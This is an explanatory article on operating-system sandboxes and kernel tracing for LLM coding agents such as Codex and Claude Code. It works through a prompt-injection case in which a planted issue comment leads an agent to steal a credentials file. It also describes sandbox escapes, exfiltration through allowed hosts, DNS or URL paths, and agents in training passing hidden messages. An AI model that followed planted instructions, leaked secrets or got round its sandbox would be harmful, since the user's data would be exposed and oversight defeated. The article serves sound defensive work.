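# Operating-system sandboxes and kernel event tracing for LLM agents

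## What the operating system controls when an agent acts

An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it produces leads to actions on a computer. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might read the source files, change them and run the tests. Each of these actions passes through the operating system's kernel, the privileged core that controls memory, disks and network connections and shares them among programs. Two kinds of security tools rely on this. A sandbox runs a program under limits on files, processes and network access that are imposed from outside the program. Kernel event tracing records process, file and network events at points inside the kernel. Both are older than LLM agents, and neither requires knowing what happens inside the model.

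### From a sentence to a system call

A language model by itself only produces text. When people say a model is "using a tool", the model is only proposing the tool call, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) point out in *From model to agent*, an engineering post from OpenAI. The harness, the program around the model that sends it prompts and reads its tool requests, carries out the call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. One turn of conversation may contain hundreds of tool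 requests.

The most important tool here is the shell tool, which runs commands. In Codex, its definition has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. To look at a project's README file, the model outputs a short structured text that names the tool `shell` and the command `cat README.md`. The harness then starts a new process on the machine to run `cat`, an ordinary program for printing files. Nothing touches the disk until `cat` makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to open and read the file. In the hosted service that Xu and colleagues describe, the processes run in an isolated environment on the provider's side instead of on the user's machine, but the order of events is the same.

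Agents often also use separate tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a convention for offering tools to a model. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. The MCP tools' system calls still reach a kernel, possibly on another company's computer, but restrictions on the processes that the harness starts for the shell do not apply to them.

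`cat` has to go through the kernel to read a file because the processor has two modes, user mode and kernel mode. According to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, Windows runs applications in user mode and its core components in kernel mode, and it gives each application a process with a private address space. The hardware enforces the division. Coding Horror's *Understanding User and Kernel Mode* explains that user-mode code triggers an exception if it tries a privileged instruction or touches memory it has no access to, and only that application crashes. A user-mode program, whether `cat` or a script the model has just written, therefore cannot operate the disk or the network card directly. Instead, it makes a system call, the processor switches to kernel mode, and kernel code either performs the operation or returns an error.

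The kernel decides by looking at the process that makes the request. Every Linux process carries numeric user and group identifiers. According to the manual page *credentials(7)*, the kernel uses the effective identifiers to determine permissions on shared resources such as message queues, and a separate pair, the filesystem identifiers, for files. A new process normally inherits these numbers from the process that started it. So if a programmer starts the harness from her own account, the harness passes her identifiers to the shell, which passes them to `cat`. The agent therefore has the same file permissions as the programmer. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, notes that agents typically run on a developer's own machine, alongside her source code and the SSH keys she uses to log in to other computers.

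### The reference monitor

The theory behind these checks goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely. The panel whose conclusions it reports worried less about outside intruders than about a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Login controls don't stop such a user, so the system has to limit each running program to the files, devices and other programs that an external authority has approved for that program's user.

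Anderson represents the approvals as a matrix. Each row is a subject, which is a user or program that requests access, and each column is an object, such as a file or a device. The cell A[s, o] lists the operations that subject s may perform on object o. The reference monitor checks every request (s, o, r), where r is an operation such as reading or writing, and grants it if and only if r appears in A[s, o]. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes operating systems in the same terms, with system calls as the requests.

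Anderson sets three conditions for a mechanism that implements the idea:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

He then applies them to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism did not check every access. If GCOS III is itself counted as part of the checking mechanism, then the mechanism was too large to analyze completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with supporting software. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson notes only that several teams had already penetrated it.

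Today's Linux and Windows kernels are far larger than GCOS III, so they fail the size condition by a wider margin. They come closer to meeting the condition that every access be checked, because the hardware lets a user-mode program reach the disk or the network only through the kernel. Confidence in these kernels rests on long use and many repairs, not on proof. Wang and Zheng therefore exclude kernel flaws from the threats their sandbox addresses.

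### A failing test and a planted comment

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads the comments on the matching report in the project's issue tracker. In one of them, a stranger instructs the agent to read a credentials file in the programmer's home directory and send the contents to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which someone gets an agent to follow their instructions by placing them in material it reads.

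Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tested a similar case on a coding agent told to download and build a C project. The project's README led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt that presented stealing a system file as a necessary part of the build. The agent read the file and sent it to a collection server.

In the failing-test example, the main Linux system calls on each side are these:

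| System calls | Repairing the test | Following the planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| `clone`, `execve` (create a process, load a program into it) | Start a shell, then the test runner | Start a shell, then a program that can send data |
| `openat`, `read` (open a file, read it) | Read the source file and the failing test | Read the credentials file |
| `openat`, `write` (open a file, change it) | Correct the source file | Not needed |
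| `socket`, `connect`, `sendto` (prepare and make a connection, send data) | Request the comments from the issue tracker | Send the credentials to the outside address |

Every system call in the right-hand column also occurs in the middle column, so a rule that blocked all file reads or all connections would stop both the theft and the repair. The calls differ in which file or address they use, which the kernel can check.

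The triple (s, o, r) does not include the reason for a request. The kernel opens the credentials file if the process may read it and refuses otherwise, whether the programmer requested the read, the stranger's comment prompted it, or the model mistook the file for part of the test's configuration. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) states that a program's limits follow the user for whom it runs, and that whether this user also wrote it is "immaterial". *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on kernel tracing for agents, similarly treats the whole agent framework as untrusted and names prompt injection, hallucination and faults in the framework itself as alternative causes of the same harmful system calls.

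This protection works even if nobody recognises the planted comment as an attack, and the stranger can't get around it by wording the comment more cleverly. But it works only if somebody has given the agent narrower permissions than the programmer has. If the agent runs under her ordinary account, every system call in the table succeeds.

### Proper and improper uses of one permission

Ignoring the agent's reasons also limits what the operating system can enforce. Suppose the test in the example fails because it cannot log in to a database, and the repair requires the credentials file. The proper read and the improper read are then the same triple, so no entry in the matrix can permit one and refuse the other.

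Researchers call the underlying problem the semantic gap, which is the difference between what a system call shows and what the action means or was meant to achieve. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets out to tidy some code but inserts a backdoor because of a malicious instruction it picks up from a web search. A monitor in the application records a successful tool call, while one at the kernel records a shell process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that anything went wrong.

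Narrower permissions reduce the problem but do not remove it. Wang and Zheng argue that prompt injection is dangerous when an agent combines access to private data, outside communication and exposure to untrusted text, and they concede that a legitimate step often needs all three at once. In those cases, confining a single process cannot separate them. They propose dividing the task into stages with different permissions, which helps if the task can be divided that way. The person designing the stages has to judge whether it can.

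Security engineers encountered a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so its maintainers had given it permission to write there. It also wrote debugging output to any file that the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. A confused deputy is a trusted program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. An agent does the same when it reads the credentials file on a stranger's instruction.

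Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one token for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so a user could not make it write to the billing file just by naming that file.

I think it is hasty to expect the same cure to work for agents. One might object on Hardy's behalf that it would fail only if the tokens were badly chosen. A harness can give the shell access to the project directory alone, which protects the credentials file in the original example.

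It does not help in the database variant, because the repair needs the token too. The compiler's programmers knew in advance what each write was for, whereas an agent works this out from text as it runs. According to Bolin, Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. But these roles are only further input to the model. If the model follows the comment anyway, the resulting system calls contain no record of the roles.

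### Refusing and recording

A kernel-level control can prevent an operation by refusing it before it takes effect, or audit it by letting it proceed and recording it. Wang and Zheng offer both in one interface, where a rule can allow a system call, deny it with an error code, or return "audit", which allows the call and flags it.

In the failing-test example, prevention means that `openat` on the credentials file returns an error. The program prints an error message, the harness adds it to the next prompt, and the model continues. The comment is still in the prompt, so the model may well try again by some other means, and the policy has to block those attempts too. With audit alone, the program reads the file and sends it. The record may show the programmer which process opened which file, so she can revoke the stolen credentials, but it cannot bring the data back.

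Prevention requires someone to write the right rule beforehand, and a rule that is too strict breaks the repair. An audit record doesn't interrupt the agent and can capture actions that nobody foresaw, but it may omit some events by design. Cui and colleagues record file operations only after they succeed, so their record would not show a refused attempt to access the credentials file as a file access.

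The two also differ in their trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Anderson did not use the term, but he insisted that any program exempt from the checks counts as part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. For prevention, the base includes the processor, the kernel and whatever installs the policy. Wang and Zheng add to this base the agent runtime that embeds the sandbox and a supervisor, a helper process that decides cases that fixed kernel rules cannot settle.

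To audit an agent, Cui and colleagues trust the hardware, the kernel, the privileged program that loads their monitor, and eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The audit also depends on trusting the program that receives the events and the place where it stores them, since an agent that could edit the log could erase the record of its own actions.

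Neither the sandbox nor the tracer depends on the language model behaving correctly, and only the sandbox depends on the harness. If a fault in the harness starts a command outside the sandbox, the command runs without the sandbox's limits, but a tracer that follows the harness and all its child processes still records what the command did.

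## Restricting files, processes and system calls

The programmer has to run an agent's commands with fewer permissions than her own to keep them away from her credentials file. She could create a separate user account for the agent, but that requires administrator rights, and she would have to decide which project files the two accounts share. Linux and macOS also let ordinary users restrict their own processes, and coding agents use these features to build their sandboxes.

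### The mechanisms on Linux

Namespaces control what a process can see. Normally all processes on a machine share one file tree, one list of running processes and one set of network connections. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one of these. For instance, a group with its own mount namespace can have a file tree that lacks the programmer's home directory. If a program in the group tries to open the credentials file in that directory, it gets a file-not-found error.

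Setting up most namespaces takes administrator rights. User namespaces remove this obstacle by giving an ordinary user those rights over her own group of processes and nothing else. Bubblewrap, a small command-line tool, uses them to put together a file tree and start a program in it. Codex builds its default tree in three steps:

1. It mounts the whole disk read-only.
2. It mounts the project directory over this as writable.
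3. It mounts a few of the project's subdirectories, such as `.git`, as read-only again.

Each mount hides whatever was already at its path, so the order of mounts matters. To limit reading as well, Codex starts from an empty directory tree and adds only the directories a command needs.

User namespaces also expose kernel code that ordinary users could not otherwise reach, so some Linux distributions restrict them. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from creating user namespaces until an administrator adds an exception.

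Landlock limits which paths a process may use without changing the file tree. A program creates a ruleset, adds rules that each grant rights such as reading or writing below some directory, and applies the ruleset to itself. The kernel then refuses any type of operation the ruleset covers unless a rule grants it. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any. At first, Landlock restricted only file access. According to Wang and Zheng, Landlock version 4 added restrictions on TCP ports, and version 6, which came with Linux 6.12, added restrictions on signals and certain local sockets.

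A Landlock rule covers everything below its directory, and the form of Landlock that Codex has used can't remove those rights from one subdirectory. This makes it hard to express a policy such as "the project is writable except for `.git`". *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex as combining Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Codex has since made bubblewrap its default and keeps Landlock as a fallback for policies without such exceptions.

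Seccomp filters limit which system calls a process may make. At each call, the kernel runs a small filter program that receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. The filter can, for example, allow the call, make it fail with an error code or kill the process. Some arguments are pointers, which are the memory addresses of the real values, and the filter cannot read the memory at those addresses. Because `openat` takes the file name as a pointer, a filter can block `openat` altogether, but it cannot block access to the credentials file while allowing access to the source file that the agent has to repair. The arguments of `socket` are plain numbers, so a filter can block network sockets and still allow other kinds. Codex uses seccomp in this way to block the network. Claude Code has an optional filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

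The no-new-privileges flag stops a process from gaining extra privileges by starting a setuid program. On Linux, setuid programs such as `sudo` run with their owner's permissions no matter who starts them, and the owner is usually the administrator. Neither the process nor its descendants can clear the flag once it is set. The kernel requires the flag before an ordinary user's process can apply a seccomp filter or a Landlock ruleset. Otherwise the user could start a setuid program under a filter that makes some of its system calls fail, and a program not written to handle those failures might do harm with its administrator rights.

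Codex sets the `no_new_privs` flag only after starting bubblewrap, because on some systems bubblewrap is a setuid program and would not work with the flag on. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an outside account of Codex's code, describes the sequence. Codex starts bubblewrap, and a second copy of the sandbox program inside the new file tree sets the flag and installs the seccomp filter. That copy then replaces itself with the command that the model requested.

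### Child processes, and Seatbelt on macOS

Child processes inherit namespaces, Landlock rulesets, seccomp filters and the no-new-privileges flag, and keep them when they load a different program. Limiting only the shell would achieve little, because a single test run can involve dozens of processes. The shell starts a test runner, which starts a compiler, which starts a linker. With inheritance, a script that the model has just written runs under the same limits as a standard command such as `cat`. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the limits in Codex.

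However, only processes started by a sandboxed command inherit its restrictions. If the command sends a request to a program that was already running outside the sandbox, that program carries it out with its own permissions, much as Hardy's compiler did. Anthropic's documentation warns about Docker, whose background service creates containers on the host. A command that can connect to this service's socket effectively has access to the whole machine, whatever its own file rules are. A sandbox meant to restrict files therefore also has to restrict local sockets.

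On macOS, Seatbelt handles most of these restrictions. It takes a text profile that lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing below certain paths, opening connections and starting programs. The `sandbox-exec` command starts a program under a profile, which the kernel enforces and child processes inherit. Codex generates a profile to match the mode the user has chosen.

On macOS too, a sandboxed command could act through a program outside the sandbox, because applications can control each other through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these messages by default. According to Anthropic, if a user allows them, sandboxed commands can launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

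### Default access in current coding agents

Claude Code and Codex use nearly the same components but differ in whether the user gets a sandbox without asking for one. In Claude Code she has to turn it on, with the command `/sandbox` or in a settings file. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. The main defaults for commands that the model runs are these:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
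|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Commands may read | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | The whole disk, unless the user narrows it |
| Commands may write | The working directory, a temporary directory, and directories the user adds | The workspace, meaning the current directory and temporary directories |
| On Linux | Bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
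| On macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| If the sandbox cannot do its job | Runs commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting | Refuses policies that it cannot enforce |

The Codex column describes workspace-write mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex recommends this mode for folders under version control, where the user can undo edits, and read-only mode for other folders. In read-only mode, Codex needs approval to edit files or run commands.

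The sandbox in the Claude Code column applies only to shell commands and their child processes. The harness checks separate permission rules for Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a programmer turns on the sandbox and denies access to her credentials file, the operating system stops `cat` from reading it, but she relies on the harness working correctly to stop the file-reading tool.

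Both agents also provide a way to run commands outside the sandbox if they fail inside it. In Claude Code, the model can request to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the user decides, a classifier model decides, or the command runs without approval. If the planted comment has misled the model, the model may well make this request to carry out the stranger's instruction, and whoever approves requests is then the only protection left. A setting disables the retry. OpenAI describes a managed configuration for its own use of Codex that permits only the two sandboxed modes.

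The available evidence on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is weaker. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, a comparison by the company Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that Cursor's commands could read the full system but write only to the workspace, and had no network access by default. They do not say whether the user has to switch the sandbox on. Their account of Cursor may be unreliable, because they also report that Claude Code can read only the current directory, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation. The comparison dates from February 2026, so it may also be out of date.

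### Sandlock's division of labour

The agents above fix most of their policy before a command starts. *Sandlock*, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, is designed for policies that also depend on what the command does as it runs. For example, an install step needs the network, but the test step after it does not. Nobody can specify in advance when the install step will end and the test step will begin, because the model generates the commands as it goes.

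Wang and Zheng's design makes each decision at the earliest point where it can be made soundly. The kernel enforces rules that can be stated before the command starts. Landlock restricts which paths the command can read and write, and a seccomp filter refuses system calls that no command should make. A supervisor, which is an ordinary process outside the sandbox, makes the decisions that depend on run-time values. These values include the number of processes the command has already created, the arguments it is about to pass to a new program and, for some network rules, the destination it is trying to connect to.

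A seccomp feature called user notification links the two parts. Besides allowing or refusing a call, a filter can suspend the process that made it and send the request to the supervisor. The supervisor can refuse the call with an error code, let it continue, or perform the operation itself and return the result. The new process applies its restrictions, then waits for the supervisor to report that it is ready before loading the requested command, so that no call gets past the supervisor.

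The supervisor can apply more detailed rules than either Landlock or seccomp, but sending it everything would add overhead, because each notification requires a trip between processes. The supervisor is also part of the trusted computing base, so every additional decision it makes means more new code that has to be correct. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines in total, which is small next to a kernel, but it has been used far less.

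The supervisor counts new processes and returns an error if they exceed the maximum. It also adds up the memory that a command requests and ends the command if the total is too high. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy programs. They recommend control groups, a kernel facility that limits resources at the point of allocation, against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

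Sandlock refuses an operation if neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can enforce the policy reliably, and it won't start on a kernel whose Landlock is older than version 6. The Landlock code in Codex that OpenOxide describes instead ran with reduced isolation on kernels older than 5.13, without reporting an error. Continuing is convenient on an old laptop, but the user may rely on restrictions that are not in force. Claude Code carries the same risk because, by default, it runs commands unsandboxed when bubblewrap is missing, but it has a setting that stops it from starting instead.

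Sandlock can also divide a task into stages by connecting several sandboxes with pipes. In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage is allowed to read a private data file and passes its text to another stage that has no access to the file's directory. If someone takes over the later stage, it still cannot open the file. But the sandbox allows any text through a pipe, so if an early stage in the failing-test example reads the issue comments, it can pass on the stranger's instruction with everything else.

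The evidence that Sandlock works as described is limited. Wang and Zheng, who wrote the sandbox, ran ten checks, including reading and writing inside and outside the permitted paths, opening a private file from the wrong stage, and exceeding a limit of four processes. All ten gave the result the policy required. However, the checks tested only ordinary function, and none involved a deliberate attempt to escape the sandbox.

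### Checking an argument that can change

A supervisor that reads a command's arguments has to deal with a race. Suppose the policy lets a command connect to one address only. `connect` passes the address as a pointer, and a program can have several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. A simple supervisor could then fail like this:

1. One thread calls `connect`. The kernel suspends that thread and notifies the supervisor.
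2. The supervisor reads the address in the program's memory, finds that the policy permits it, and lets the call continue.
3. Before the kernel resumes the call, another thread writes a different address to the same place in memory.
4. The kernel reads the address again and connects to the new one.

The supervisor approved one value and the kernel used another, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Tools that intercept system calls have long been prone to it, and Wang and Zheng credit Garfinkel with cataloguing such problems in 2003.

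Sandlock avoids this race by making the call on the child's behalf. The supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then obtains a duplicate of the child's socket, which is possible because a socket is a kernel object that two processes can share. The supervisor calls `connect` on the duplicate with the copied address, and the child receives the result. The other thread can still overwrite the original address, but this doesn't affect the call, which uses the copy. Before relying on what it has read, the supervisor also confirms with the kernel that the request still belongs to a living process, in case the child has exited and another process has taken its place.

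This does not work for `execve`, which replaces the program in the calling process, so a supervisor that made the call for the child would replace itself. Instead, Sandlock stops every thread and process that shares the child's memory before it reads the arguments, so that none of them can change the arguments before the call runs. If the system's settings prevent Sandlock from stopping them, it refuses the `execve`.

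The supervisor does not show file paths to the code that makes run-time decisions. Landlock enforces the path rules instead. Because Landlock is part of the kernel, it checks the same file that the kernel is about to open.

### What a command's name can tell

Although Sandlock reads the arguments of `execve` safely, Wang and Zheng warn against relying on them. The program that embeds Sandlock can supply a Python or Rust function that receives each event and returns a verdict. If that function refuses any command called `curl`, a common download tool, a model that can write code can get around it by writing a few lines that do the same job under another name. Wang and Zheng therefore treat the name as a signal about what is happening and leave containment to the kernel's rules.

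The signal is still useful because the function can watch for the start of the test runner, then withdraw network access and block further paths for the rest of the run. The kernel enforces these rules on everything that runs afterwards, whatever its name. If the function fails to recognise the test runner, it never tightens the rules, so the initial rules have to be acceptable on their own.

Trusting a command because its name is familiar is also risky. Cohen and Fogel describe a vulnerability in Cursor, published in January 2026, in which a list of permitted commands gave no protection because someone could change the settings under which those commands ran. Cursor checked each command against the list separately, but the changed settings altered what the command did.

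Some tools, such as Docker, do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the user can list text patterns for commands that should run outside it with the user's full access. Claude Code applies these patterns narrowly. Every command on a line has to match, and a line that redirects output to a file stays in the sandbox even if it matches. A command kept in the sandbox by mistake may fail, but the user stays protected. Broad patterns are riskier, and Anthropic warns that if one covers a script in the working directory, the agent can write the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

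### Changes that wait for approval

Under the restrictions described so far, an operation either takes effect or fails. A sandbox can also let a command write files but keep the changes out of the real project.

When a command opens a file for writing, Sandlock's supervisor directs the changes to a separate directory. If the command later reads that file, the supervisor provides the changed version, and it provides the original of any file the command has not changed. When the command lists a directory, the supervisor merges the original entries with the changes. Tests inside the sandbox can therefore run against an agent's repaired code while the project directory still holds the old code.

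When the command finishes, the user or the program that embeds Sandlock can commit the changes to the project, discard them or set them aside for inspection. A dry-run mode lets them preview the changes. Sandlock can also record the changes through a special filesystem, BranchFS, which avoids a call to the supervisor for each file operation and makes it possible to limit how much the command can write.

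Capturing changes helps most when nobody can write a precise rule beforehand. The programmer does not know which source files the repair will touch, so she has to make the whole project writable, and that policy cannot stop the agent from deleting the wrong test. With captured changes, she can see the deletion before it takes effect. She still has to notice it, though, and she may only skim a long list of changes to unfamiliar code.

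Only file changes can be deferred in this way. If the command has sent a message or altered a record in a remote database, discarding the captured files does not undo that. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the user commits, but they leave this to future work. Holding requests back would not suit a command that needs the response to one request before it can make the next.

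### Broad default read access

By default, Claude Code and Codex both protect files much better against changes than against reading. With the sandbox on, a command that the agent runs because of the stranger's comment cannot change the programmer's credentials file, but it can still read the file by calling `openat` and then `read`. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier version of the Claude Code documentation, lists the Amazon cloud credentials file and the SSH key directory among the things a sandboxed command can read.

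Broad read access is practical because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered over many directories, and a build fails if the policy leaves one out. Network rules only partly address the risk, though vendors might argue that reading does no damage if the data cannot leave. Even with the network turned off for commands, the harness sends their output to the model's provider with the next prompt, unless the model runs on the same machine. For this reason, Cohen and Fogel count anything a command prints as data that can leak.

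Users can restrict the default access further. In Claude Code, they can deny reads of the whole home directory and then allow the project directory, because the more specific path takes precedence. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings applies only to shell commands, while a rule that denies the Read tool applies to that tool and is also added to the sandbox's configuration. Anthropic doesn't supply a list of credential files, so users have to know where theirs are.

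Codex's permission profiles, still in beta, mark paths as `read`, `write` or `deny`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, and for the same path `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. A strict profile denies access to the root of the disk but allows reading a minimal set of system directories and writing in the workspace. Profiles can also deny access to files by pattern, such as all files ending in `.env`, where developers often store passwords. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how many levels of directories it searches. Matching files below that depth would stay readable.

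None of these rules helps if the test in the example needs the credentials. Claude Code partly solves this with what Anthropic calls masking. On Linux, a command that reads the credentials file gets a placeholder. When the command sends the placeholder in a request, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value, but only for hosts that the user has approved, so the command can log in without receiving the secret.

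Masking suits web services but does not help with the database in the example, because most database drivers ignore the proxy and, as Anthropic notes, cannot connect from inside the sandbox. The programmer would have to run that test outside the sandbox, where it again has her full access, or give the agent a test database whose credentials are not worth stealing.

### Trusted programs that use the agent's files

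*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports sandbox escapes found in four coding agents. In almost all of them, the agent only wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on. The operating system enforces the policy correctly in such cases, so stronger enforcement would not help. Preventing these escapes requires changing which files the agent may write, or when and how other programs use them.

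Both vendors block writes to certain files inside the otherwise writable project. Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and its own configuration directory `.codex` read-only. Claude Code protects its settings, the files from which it loads tools and automatic actions, shell startup files and the settings directories of common editors. Ordinary permission rules cannot lift this protection, so the user would have to turn off the file restrictions as a whole. On Linux, Claude Code also protects files that do not exist yet by putting an empty read-only file in place of each one while a command runs.

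Such protection interferes with ordinary work. Git has to write to `.git` to record a commit, so in Codex a commit must run outside the sandbox, normally with the user's approval. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that contain configuration and hooks (scripts that git runs automatically), so a commit can succeed inside the sandbox. Some merges still fail there because git tries to replace a protected file. A more serious weakness is that a list of protected paths covers only the programs its authors thought of. A new editor extension, for example, may read a project file that is not on the list.

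The sandbox's settings need the same care, because a programmer who downloads a stranger's code may also download a settings file for her agent. Claude Code does not let a project's settings turn off the file restrictions. It does accept some other project settings that loosen the sandbox, unless an administrator, or the user in the launch command, has forbidden unsandboxed commands.

Reviewing changes before anything uses them does not require a complete list. OpenAI advises users to start from a clean state in version control and to review the agent's changes as they would a colleague's. This is good practice for code, but a git diff omits the contents of `.git` and normally any files git is set to ignore. The review may also come too late, because an editor can read a new file as soon as it appears in the project. Sandlock's captured changes avoid both problems because they include every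 file the command wrote and stay out of the project directory until somebody commits them.

Another remedy is to move the trusted programs inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, so that the same boundary contains its shell commands, file tools, MCP servers and the actions it triggers automatically. Programs that stay outside and open the same project, such as the programmer's editor, still need one of the other remedies.

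## Restricting the network

Claude Code and Codex let commands read most of the disk by default, so the network policy is often what stops stolen data from leaving the machine. In the failing-test example, the agent has to fetch the comments from the issue tracker, so the programmer can't turn the network off for its commands. She needs a policy that allows this request but blocks the one that sends her credentials to the stranger.

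### One request from program to server

Suppose the agent runs a program that fetches the comments over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web protocol HTTP. The program has the tracker's host name but needs a numeric address to connect, so it queries a name server, part of the Domain Name System (DNS). A sandbox can send all lookups to its own name server, which resolves only names on an allowlist of permitted destinations.

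Restricting DNS lookups is weak on its own, because a program that already knows an IP address doesn't need a lookup. A program can also send data out by putting it in the name it looks up. If the name server doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner, who can then read the name. A sandbox that blocks every connection but forwards lookups for any name can therefore still leak data.

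Next, the program calls `connect` with an address and a port, normally 443 for HTTPS. The sandbox can check both, but it cannot identify from them which site the program is contacting, since hosting companies serve many sites from one address.

Many sandboxes therefore block direct connections and allow access only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. The sandboxed program sends the proxy a host name, and the proxy checks the name, looks up the address and connects, so the program needs no lookups of its own. Programs that cannot use a proxy fail, as most database drivers do in Claude Code. Sandlock avoids part of this problem by redirecting web connections to its proxy, so the program does not have to be set up to use one.

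The request finally reaches the tracker's server with a method, such as GET to read or POST to submit, and a path that identifies the comments. The server checks any credential sent with the request and applies its own permissions to the credential's account.

### What encryption hides, and the price of removing it

HTTPS encrypts the method, path, headers and content between the program and the server. A proxy between them can see the address, the amount of data and usually a host name, because the program sends one to connect. The proxy cannot confirm that the encrypted request is for that host or distinguish reading a comment from posting one.

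To check more, the proxy has to pose as the server. It presents a certificate for the tracker signed by its own certificate authority, reads the request, checks it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real tracker. The program accepts the certificate only if it trusts that authority, so the sandbox has to install the authority's certificate. Programs that keep their own list of authorities won't connect until somebody configures them separately.

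The proxy also becomes part of the trusted computing base and handles every password and response unencrypted. If it doesn't check the real server's certificate, an impostor could receive the request without the program detecting it. Decryption is optional in Sandlock, but without it the HTTPS policy covers only addresses and ports.

Wang and Zheng found that when the supervisor checked network calls, the median round trip for a short message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. An agent would hardly notice this delay, because a call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Policies that restrict only TCP ports avoid the supervisor's delay because the kernel enforces them through Landlock. Wang and Zheng did not measure how long decryption takes.

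### Sending data out through an allowed address

An allowlist of addresses does not fully determine where data goes. Wang and Zheng give the example of `api.openai.com` on port 443, which an agent may need access to when querying a model. A program allowed to connect there can also reach attacker-controlled endpoints behind the same address.

The attacker may not need a separate endpoint to receive the credentials. In the failing-test example, the planted comment could contain an instruction to post them as another comment on the same public tracker, where the attacker can read them. The tracker's address and host name are both on the allowlist.

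Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and allows only the resulting address. This pinning prevents the owner of a permitted name from redirecting connections during the run, for example to a machine inside the programmer's own network. Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards such as "every host under this domain", because the supervisor needs specific addresses to compare. Pinning can break a long run if a service moves to a new address, and it doesn't protect against the comment on the public tracker, where the address is correct.

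Method and path rules do address that case, because the programmer can allow GET requests for the comments on this one issue and refuse POST requests to the tracker. The allowed path has to be narrow, since a GET request can carry data in the path itself. OpenAI describes agents in training that passed messages to one another this way. The rules also take work to write for each service, and applying them to HTTPS traffic requires decrypting it.

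Rules that restrict HTTP methods and paths help less with the model API, because legitimate requests are already POSTs containing long text, and stolen data could be sent using the same method and path.

Sandlock allows a task to be divided into stages, which avoids having to judge each request. Wang and Zheng propose removing network access from the stage exposed to untrusted content and keeping that content out of the stage with network access. For the failing test, a plain download program with no access to private files could fetch the comments and pipe them to a model in a stage whose commands cannot connect anywhere. If the comment takes over that stage, the commands it prompts have no network connection for sending the credentials.

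The harness still sends the commands' output to the model's provider, and the division fails if the test needs a remote database.

### Proxies that hold the credentials

The programmer can also keep the secret away from the agent altogether. A credential proxy stores it outside the sandbox and adds it to permitted requests on their way out:

1. The program sends a request with no credential, or with a placeholder.
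2. The proxy checks the host, method and path.
3. It removes any credential that the program supplied and inserts the stored one.
4. It sends the request on and returns the server's response.

Claude Code's masking, described in the previous section, is a version that uses placeholders. The proxy has to read and alter the request, so it must either decrypt HTTPS or receive unencrypted HTTP from the program over a local connection.

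In the model API example, the planted comment could supply the stranger's API key, so that anything the agent uploads with it goes to the stranger's account. If the proxy removes the key the program sends and substitutes the programmer's, the upload goes to the programmer's account instead.

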